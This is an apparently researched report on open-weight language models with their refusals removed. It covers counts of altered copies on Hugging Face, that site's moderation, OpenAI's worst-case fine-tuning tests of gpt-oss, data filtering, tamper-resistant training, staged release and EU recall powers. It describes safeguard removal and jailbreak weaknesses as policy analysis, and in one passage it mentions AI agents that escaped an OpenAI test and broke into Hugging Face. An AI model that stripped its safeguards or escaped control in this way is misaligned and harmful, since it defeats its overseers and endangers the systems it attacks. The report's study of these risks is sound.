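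GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The tasks did not state a malicious purpose. Security researchers do this kind of work to test defences, so a model that always refused would be less useful to them. But the lack of refusals means that GLM-5.2's good result on the 30 openly malicious requests is weak evidence of how it responds to users who don't state their intent. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

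CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easy the models are to misuse, because it tested only misuse through prompts, and anyone who hosts a model can also remove its refusals. People who want weak refusals can keep using R1, or they can remove the refusals from a newer model and also gain seventeen months of progress in capability.

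## Hugging Face and the copies with safeguards removed

Removing the refusals trained into an open-weight model takes little compute, and by mid-2026 Hugging Face listed thousands of derivatives altered in this way. Someone who wants a recent model without refusals can usually download one that another person has already modified.

Unlike the original developer, Hugging Face can take down the pages that offer these copies. How much this limits access depends on which models the company is willing to remove and where else people can get them.

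### Counting the altered models

The number of models on Hugging Face altered by one common technique grew about tenfold in two years. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the US public broadcaster NPR, gives about 600 in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives more than 6,500 for July, but his figure covers three labels that uploaders use, so the two figures can't be used to measure growth from May to July.

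The Financial Times published another set of figures in May 2026, in an article that The Irish Times also ran as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The maker of a tool for removing refusals told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Both numbers are his claims, and he has an interest in showing that the tool is popular.

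| Date | What the figure covers | Number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Models on Hugging Face altered by one technique | about 600 | NPR |
| May 2026 | The same | over 6,000 | NPR |
| May 2026 | Models made with one tool | over 3,500 | The toolmaker |
| May 2026 | Downloads of those models | 13 million | The toolmaker |
| July 2026 | Models on Hugging Face with any of three labels | over 6,500 | Stokel-Walker |

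Altered models are a small part of Hugging Face. The site hosts more than 3 million models (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), so the 6,500 altered models are about 0.2% of the total. The toolmaker's 13 million downloads average about 3,700 per model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. The toolmaker's downloads would be about 0.6% of that, though the periods differ.

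### Why the counts do not measure harm

A count of altered models gives a version of a small, outdated model the same weight as a version of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026 as a successor to the GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, without its safeguards, complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. One such model could matter more than hundreds of weaker ones. A count can also include the same altered model several times, because people upload versions at different levels of precision.

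People can also fake download counts. In May 2026 a page imitating an OpenAI model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The page installed software that stole passwords and other data. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that somebody probably inflated the count to make the page look trustworthy.

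Some models that supposedly have their safeguards removed harm only the people who download them. In November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five that carried a Windows trojan, which gives an attacker control of the victim's computer. At least two of the five were advertised as "uncensored", according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). People downloaded the infected models 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them.

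The larger gap is that nobody can see what people do with an altered model on their own computers. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested altered versions of Meta's and Google's models, which responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. But the evidence about how people use such models is anecdotal. NPR mentions accounts on X that said they had made pornography, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a user of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls. None of these examples is an attack that somebody is known to have carried out with an altered model.

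### A policy based on what a model is designed for

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to the policy text quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can remove a model or suspend an account, and an uploader who disagrees can complain by email. Hugging Face can also moderate models that fit none of the prohibited categories case by case, but ConductAtlas notes that the policy gives no criteria or process for doing so.

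The policy bans models "designed" for attacks, but this ban does not clearly apply to a model without refusals if its uploader says that it has no particular purpose. Such a model will help with an attack on a hospital's computers, but it will also help with a crime novel or an authorised security test.

Another part of the policy seems to fit altered models better. According to ConductAtlas's summary, users must take steps to reduce the risk before uploading anything that could be used to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Removing a model's refusals increases that risk. When the Financial Times and Alice tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, it wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. Hugging Face could probably cite this rule to remove many altered models, but the thousands still on the site suggest that it does not interpret the policy so strictly.

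Hugging Face has long acknowledged that moderating models is hard. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a tension between openness and "less risk control", and says that the potential for harmful output grows as models become able to produce more kinds of content. Moderators can judge a photograph by looking at it, but to judge a model they have to run it and then decide which of its many possible uses should count.

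### One removal in October

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations, but it left similar models up. A month later the model's uploader still offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 and another altered version of GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions. The uploader claimed that this version of GLM-5.3 refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

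Other uploaders openly marketed models for attacks. One described a version of GLM-5.3 as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. This model seems to breach the policy at least as clearly as the one Hugging Face removed.

Hugging Face has not publicly explained why it removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and not others, and it did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked. It may have acted on a complaint about that page alone, or objected to the model's name. If the name was the problem, an uploader could satisfy the company by publishing the same weights under a milder name, without changing what the model can do.

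Hugging Face's removals have been inconsistent before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar models of Joe Biden. That time a co-founder did give reasons for one removal: the underlying software's terms ruled out "political purposes", and Hugging Face's own terms prohibited impersonation without consent. Both reasons seem to apply equally to the Biden models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, which Hugging Face's content policy forbids.

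Malware is easier for Hugging Face to moderate than models with their safeguards removed. It harms the site's own users, a scanner can detect it, and nobody argues that it should stay. Altered models are also easy to find, since uploaders label them so that people can search for them, and the published counts depend on those labels. Deciding which ones to remove is harder. If Hugging Face deleted everything with a certain label, uploaders would soon stop using it, and moderators and researchers would lose an easy way to find these models.

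### Nvidia's plans for the platform

On 3 September 2026 the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Lilly (2026) noted that day in *It's Official* that the deal still needed regulatory approval. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open and support open-weight models "from every model builder". He also wrote that Nvidia could help improve the site's "platform reliability, safety, model evaluation" and other functions.

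"Safety" might include moderation, but Huang did not say so, and he mentioned neither the content policy nor altered models in his announcement. He probably promised to support every model builder in order to reassure Nvidia's competitors and their customers. The promise doesn't prevent stricter moderation, though an uploader whose model was removed could quote it back to the company.

### What removal by a host can achieve

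Taking down altered models mainly affects casual users, as with the models Microsoft withdrew. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing the results to everyone is different. Hugging Face makes an altered model as easy to find as any other.

The user on the cybercrime forum had to ask how to get around a model's safeguards, so removing the copies from Hugging Face might have made the task just hard enough to stop him. But another user recommended a tool for removing refusals, which is on GitHub and would still be available there after any removal by Hugging Face. GitHub told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits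 security researchers.

Copies also move between hosts. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, the image-model sharing site Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people. It gave uploaders a short notice period before removing the models. Users organised on Discord to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. The notice period was fair to uploaders who had broken no rule when they published, but it also gave everyone time to make copies. Faisal reports that one of the five infected models from November was still available on Ollama, another distribution service, after Hugging Face had disabled all five.

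Even if Hugging Face removed every altered copy of Gemma 4, anyone could download the official version and alter it again. The toolmaker said he had altered it within 90 minutes of its release. Microsoft's withdrawals did not have this weakness, because nobody outside Microsoft could easily recreate WizardLM-2 if every copy were deleted. Unless developers find a way to make refusals much harder to remove, Hugging Face could prevent new altered copies of Gemma 4 only by removing the original too, which would also take it away from people who use it for ordinary purposes.

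An article in Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should put more effort into cybersecurity. This is probably right about skilled attackers. The argument is weaker against removing the most openly criminal models, because removal is easy for a host and can still deter casual users.

### Lawful users and the publishers' defence

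Some people have good reasons to want a model that does not refuse. Security researchers need to reproduce attacks to defend against them, and police may use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack. If Hugging Face removed every altered model, these users would have to make their own or look on less reputable sites, where the risk of malware is probably higher.

In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Union of Arab Banks' *Hugging Face Hack Exposes The Open-Weight AI Cybersecurity Paradox*, the safeguards on leading American models prevented Hugging Face from using them in its defence, so it turned to an open-weight model from Z.ai. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* presents the episode as a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. The episode is weaker evidence for the benefits of copies with safeguards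 removed, because Hugging Face managed with Z.ai's own version.

The maker of the tool used to make the 3,500 models defends them by comparing AI to a search engine. He told NPR that criminal use follows from models being tools. He objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He is working to keep his tool available in case platforms start removing altered models.

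His concern about power is reasonable, because a company that trains a model can use a version without refusals internally, whatever it allows its customers to do. The comparison with a search engine is less convincing, because a page of search results does not encourage the user. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that some altered models respond with cheerful praise to a user's plan to build a bomb, and he worried about their effect on somebody with no other social contact.

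Hugging Face could restrict access to models instead of removing them. It already lets uploaders set conditions that people must accept before downloading, and it could ask for proof of a user's identity and research purpose. That would inconvenience lawful users less than a ban. But anyone who received the files could pass them on, as somebody did with LLaMA in 2023.

### Selling access to an altered model

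On 31 August 2026, a startup in Palo Alto began offering a version of GLM-5.3 with most of its refusals removed. Customers can use it through a browser or an API, so they don't need to download it or have a computer powerful enough to run it. The company advertises the model for offensive security work that other models refuse, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

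The company sets some limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, reports that customers can add their own safeguards and that the company is working on preventing violence. It had not yet introduced strong identity checks. A co-founder said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible". Security firms disagree about how much they need such a service, since some find altered models valuable for testing and others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

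The service makes an altered model easier to use but also easier to correct. Like any provider of a hosted model, the startup can change the model or switch it off for every customer at once, and anyone who wants this done knows whom to ask. A customer who loses access can still download another altered GLM-5.3 if they have the hardware to run it.

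## OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025: testing for a release that could not be undone

OpenAI planned the release of gpt-oss on the assumption that it could not fix copies people had already downloaded. It postponed the launch to run more tests. Its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, to imitate the worst that someone with the weights might do. The altered model stayed below the company's danger threshold and was little more capable than open-weight models already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

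### A launch postponed

On 11 July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would not launch its open-weight model the following week as planned. It needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and he could not say how long these would take. Gizmodo quotes his reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), Aidan Clark, a senior researcher at the company, wrote "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not later retire the model the way it retires hosted ones.

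OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, a much weaker model from before ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). They carried the Apache 2.0 licence, as WizardLM-2 had. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model came close in general tests to o4-mini, a reasoning model available only through OpenAI's servers.

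### Imitating a well-funded attacker

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper published with the models, points out that a determined attacker will alter the model first. OpenAI therefore tested altered versions of gpt-oss-120b, none of which it released. One no longer refused unsafe requests. Others had also been trained further to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

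The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it. The researchers used OpenAI's best training methods, which few real attackers would have had in 2025.

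OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, a policy for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. The framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly amplifies existing ways of causing severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without the model. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because they thought that the model was far from the threshold and that fine-tuning was unlikely to close the gap.

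The threshold matters more for open weights than for a hosted model. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology and still launched it, with stronger safeguards on its own servers. OpenAI could not have attached those safeguards to downloaded copies of gpt-oss.

### What the altered models could do

The refusals were easy to remove. After the extra training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

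The researchers then tested it on skills that someone making a biological weapon would need. Most of the questions were harmless in themselves. The table compares the results with human scores.

| Biology test | Human score for comparison | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | about 20% | Above |
| Troubleshooting in virology | 40% (average) | Above |
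| Practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 63% (80th percentile of experts); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Above the first, below the second |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median expert); 54% (a stricter baseline) | Below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile of experts) | Below |

Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered model with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 in practical knowledge and lower on the rest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528.

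In cybersecurity the extra training achieved little. On professional-level contest problems, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems, the altered model scored about three percentage points below o3. OpenAI also built five simulated networks for models to attack, and no model completed any of them unaided. Most of the model's failures came from poor time management, misuse of tools and abandoning promising approaches, which have little to do with cybersecurity.

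OpenAI's second question was whether gpt-oss would make open-weight models much more capable in biology. On most tests, at least one of R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking came close to the altered gpt-oss. The exception was the test on unpublished protocols, where gpt-oss was clearly better than all three, even before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models this training, so their comparison understated what an attacker could do with those models and overstated the altered gpt-oss's advantage.

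OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field.

### A threshold that outsiders cannot check

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights, and OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its public account of the review. METR says it did not change its conclusions but removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request.

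Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22. It writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of its recommendations, but its own table shows eight. The difference is probably because METR considers one recommendation, to set clear criteria for calling a model High, only partly addressed.

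METR's most serious criticism is that OpenAI told it that thresholds for biology had been set in advance, but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had recorded them. The choice of threshold matters because the altered model's score on the test of practical knowledge, shown in the table, would pass a threshold of 63% but fail one of 80%. METR adds that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, on published protocols, seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would call a model High. A reviewer recommended leaving that test out of the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left "a major gap".

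Both protocol tests support OpenAI's conclusion, since the altered model did worse than experts on each. OpenAI also published far more on release day than DeepSeek had for R1, including recommendations that were marked urgent but that OpenAI had rejected. But outsiders have to trust OpenAI's judgment about what level of capability is too dangerous to release.

### Foreseeing the strongest alteration

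The reasoning behind the test can be written as a condition. Let *A* be all the alterations that a capable attacker could make to the weights, *c*(*a*) the dangerous capability of the model after alteration *a*, and *T* the threshold. The release meets the standard if

max *c*(*a*) < *T*, taken over every *a* in *A*

A developer can try only some of the alterations in *A*, so its best result is a lower limit on the true maximum. A result above *T* shows that the release fails, but if the result is below *T*, an untried alteration might still exceed it. The machine-learning professor David Krueger made the same point to Canadian legislators, telling them that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University).

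Wallace and colleagues list several things they did not try. Their training data was small and included no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. They gave the model fairly simple tools and did not add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions also excluded better-funded actors. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for legitimate research and publish the result, which somebody else could then misuse.

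The set *A* also grows as training methods improve and computing gets cheaper, so a million dollars will buy a stronger alteration in later years than it did in 2025. The cybersecurity result seems particularly likely to become outdated. If gpt-oss failed mainly because it handled long tasks badly, better software for directing AI agents could raise its scores without any change to the weights.

The comparison with other open models changed before the release. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the testing, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It then concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI would have had a weaker case if it had published before those two models appeared, even though gpt-oss itself did not become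 any safer in the meantime.

Wallace and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases, so they advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

### Weaknesses known on release day

OpenAI disclosed several faults in gpt-oss when it published the weights. The most important for businesses is that users can get the gpt-oss models to break rules in the system prompt more easily than they can with o4-mini. In one test where users tried to do this, the larger gpt-oss model followed the rule in 78% of cases and the smaller one in 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. A company that runs gpt-oss may therefore be less able to stop jailbreaks through its own instructions than OpenAI is with o4-mini.

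The models also made up facts. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 49% of a set of questions about people, compared with 36% for o4-mini. OpenAI expected this, because smaller models contain less factual knowledge. It had chosen not to train the models to keep their written reasoning free of objectionable content, since that training might teach a model to hide bad intentions. The reasoning can therefore contain false or offensive passages, and OpenAI advises companies to filter it before showing it to users.

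In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss resisted ordinary jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini. CAISI's evaluation that September gives this some support, since the American models it tested, including gpt-oss, did well.

OpenAI suggests that developers address the models' weak resistance to jailbreaks by fine-tuning them against the jailbreaks they encounter. Being able to do this is an advantage of having the weights, but every company has to find the problem and do the work separately.

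### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Someone who has a model's weights and removes its refusals gains access to whatever the model learned in training. If the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data, that person also has to train the model on that material, which should take much longer.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained several models of the same design from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some of the models, they first removed text related to biological threats. Their filter searched each document for listed keywords, and about 92% of documents passed. In the strictest version, they discarded the rest. In a milder version, a classifier (a small program trained to recognise relevant text) checked some of the remaining documents and kept the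 harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology, but no better than chance on the harder of two tests of threat-related knowledge. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the subject. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of those safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models any of the missing knowledge.

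This is the strongest published result for any safeguard inside open weights, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $340 even at $10 per processor-hour, compared with a budget of a million dollars or more in OpenAI's test. Retraining a larger model would cost more, but a well-funded attacker could also train for far more than 10,000 steps.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer with each question, the filtered models did well. An attacker could get a similar effect by connecting such a model to a search engine. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. Their tests were also multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless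 in itself, so they cannot measure how much a model would help in a laboratory.

Data filtering gave OpenAI a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. The company had filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but no such reduction. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology when refusals were removed from both models. It did about as well as its general ability would predict, and the researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

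Both findings can be right. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all the relevant text they could find, while OpenAI's comparison mainly tested the effect of halving the biology data. A model may be able to learn a subject from only a few texts. The smaller study is the better experiment, since its models differed only in their data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products. But the gpt-oss result comes from a model that people use, and a filter that works for a model with 6.9 billion weights may miss too much for one with 117 billion. Casper and colleagues write that nobody yet knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

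They also find that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Mistakes also take a lot of computing time to correct. A developer may not discover that the filter failed until training ends, and training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours.

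### Making refusals harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training is for dangerous abilities that a developer cannot or does not want to filter out. It is meant to make a finished model's safeguards so hard to undo that an attacker might as well train a new model.

Safeguards for open-weight models are "immature" overall, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). One family of methods, called unlearning, trains a model to lose particular knowledge. The update describes studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples brought the knowledge back. In one case, ten examples unrelated to that knowledge were enough.

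The likely reason is that such training hides knowledge without erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research that found fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do. A little more fine-tuning removes the wrapper. This would also explain why filtered models resist for longer, since they have no hidden knowledge to recover.

Circuit breaking disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning quickly undid it, but it stopped models from using dangerous passages supplied by a user, which filtering could not do. Combining the two methods protected models better than either did alone. An attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages still defeated every combination tested.

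Attackers also have the advantage of time, because they can study the weights for years after release and use methods that did not exist when the developer had to choose a defence. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only increase the work required.

Another idea is to train dangerous abilities into separate parts of a model and leave those parts out of the release. Microsoft did something similar when it withheld the encoder from its later VibeVoice model. For language models, researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

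### What each stage of a release can reveal

A staged release lets a developer learn some of what it would learn from hosting a model, while it can still change its plans. The developer learns different things at each stage.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | Can it still turn back? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on altered copies inside the company | What a strong attacker might get out of the weights | Yes |
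| Access for chosen outside testers | Faults and dangerous abilities that its own tests missed | Yes |
| A hosted service open to the public | How people use and misuse the model, and which jailbreaks work | Yes |
| Downloads for approved users | What goes wrong when others run and alter the model themselves | Only if nobody passes the files on |
| Public weights | How the model behaves in uses that nobody planned | No |

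The hosted stage comes closest to ordinary iterative correction. If OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had been a trial run for an open release, the company would have found the fault within days and could have fixed it before publishing the weights.

Developers learn much less about deliberate misuse from that stage. People who want to misuse a model have reason to avoid a service that monitors for abuse and can close their accounts, particularly if they expect to be able to download the model soon. Ordinary hosted use also does not show a developer how the model will behave after someone alters its weights. The developer can allow fine-tuning on its own servers, but attackers may again prefer to wait for the download. The first two stages therefore matter most for deliberate misuse, and they depend on how well the testers imitate an attacker.

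Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing dual-use risks. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. But before the month ended, a startup was selling access to a version with most of its refusals removed, and altered copies later appeared on Hugging Face. The staged release did not prevent people from removing the refusals, though it may have helped Z.ai find other problems or given defenders time to prepare.

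### The frameworks of 2026

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published guidance for developers of the most capable open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts a more general framework that Concordia AI had issued in July with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many measures in the July framework rely on the developer's control of the running model, for instance to check who its users are or roll back a version. The new framework replaces these with measures that can be taken before release, or by other parties afterwards.

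It mainly asks developers to set lower danger thresholds for open weights than for hosted models. They should judge a model by what a well-resourced actor could turn it into, and give outside auditors full access to the weights. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss largely meets the request about well-resourced actors but does less well on auditor access, since the materials METR first received described experiments on an altered o4-mini. Developers should also compare a model with what is already available, and repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the data, the training or the release plan.

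The results place a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even if people remove the safeguards | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspend the release and reassess |

The condition for the green zone assumes that the safeguards will fail, so a developer cannot get a dangerous model into the zone by training it to refuse more.

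Tse and colleagues let the developer judge how low the thresholds should be. They ask it to weigh the model's abilities, the people who might misuse them and the settings in which they would use it against society's capacity to cope, but they give no numbers. A model could therefore be acceptable one year and not another, which is reasonable, but two companies could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model. METR's criticism of OpenAI's hidden thresholds would apply equally to a developer that followed this framework and kept its reasoning private. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3's release as an example of good practice, but they include no results from Z.ai's safety evaluations.

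Zhang's proposal would make such judgements easier to compare. Before testing, a developer would describe the attacker it has in mind by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Wallace and colleagues specified several of these for gpt-oss, including money, so an outsider can see that they did not consider a group with a hundred million dollars and can question whether that limit was sensible.

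China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has made broader recommendations, according to Tse and colleagues. It wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses. These measures, like Meta's licence terms for Llama, depend on users' cooperation.

Tse and colleagues advise developers to look for indirect signs of misuse after release, such as abuse of a comparable hosted model or altered copies on public sites. If a published model turns out to be in the red zone, they leave the response to others, mainly hosting sites and the companies that run the model for customers.

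## Legal powers to withdraw or recall a model

A government can order a company to stop distributing a model, and fine it for refusing. The European Union can also request a recall, but had not publicly done so as of early December 2026. In the United States, the federal government has studied open weights but has not restricted their release. In both places, the law gives authorities much more power over the company that published a model than over the people who have copies.

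### What the European Commission can request

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models (those that can competently do a wide range of tasks), such as the language models behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, through its AI Office, against providers, meaning those who develop a model and place it on the EU market.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as a power to require action, despite the word "request". The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 sets no such condition for a withdrawal or recall, which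 only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

The Commission would normally start with less drastic steps. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information. The Commission can then demand information, and evaluate the model itself if the answers are not good enough. A provider that ignores a demand, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

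Open-weight models are easier to evaluate than hosted ones because officials could download the files and start testing the same day. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiations before it could test Anthropic's hosted model Mythos.

The Act defines withdrawal (stopping further supply) and recall (getting back or disabling what is already in use) only for AI systems, so the definitions fit published weights badly. Article 93 nevertheless lets the Commission request the withdrawal or recall of a model.

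If the same definitions apply to models, they exclude many copies. A recall covers what a provider has supplied to "deployers", and people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers under the Act. Making something available on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company that gives away weights to promote its business is therefore covered, but a hobbyist who shares a copy through BitTorrent probably is not.

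### Open-source exemptions and systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four main duties for providers of general-purpose models:

1. Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities.
2. Give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training data.

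Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that allows people to use, alter and share the model. DeepSeek-R1's MIT licence allows all three. Meta's Llama licence might not qualify, since it prohibits some uses.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health and security. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the model. This definition suggests why an open licence does not exempt these models, since publishing the weights does not make a model less capable and may help the risk spread. The authorities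 also need the developer's test results most when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to stay on the market.

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under *Article 55*, starting with evaluating the model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also mentions using outside experts to test very capable models and monitoring models once they are on the market. Developers of open-weight models can do little monitoring. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the EU's voluntary code of practice takes this into account and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. Mistral AI has signed the code, but according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Meta has not.

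The European Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to meet these duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. These include Llama 4 and both the original and revised versions of DeepSeek-R1. The extension does not cover gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025.

### Information requests, but no recall

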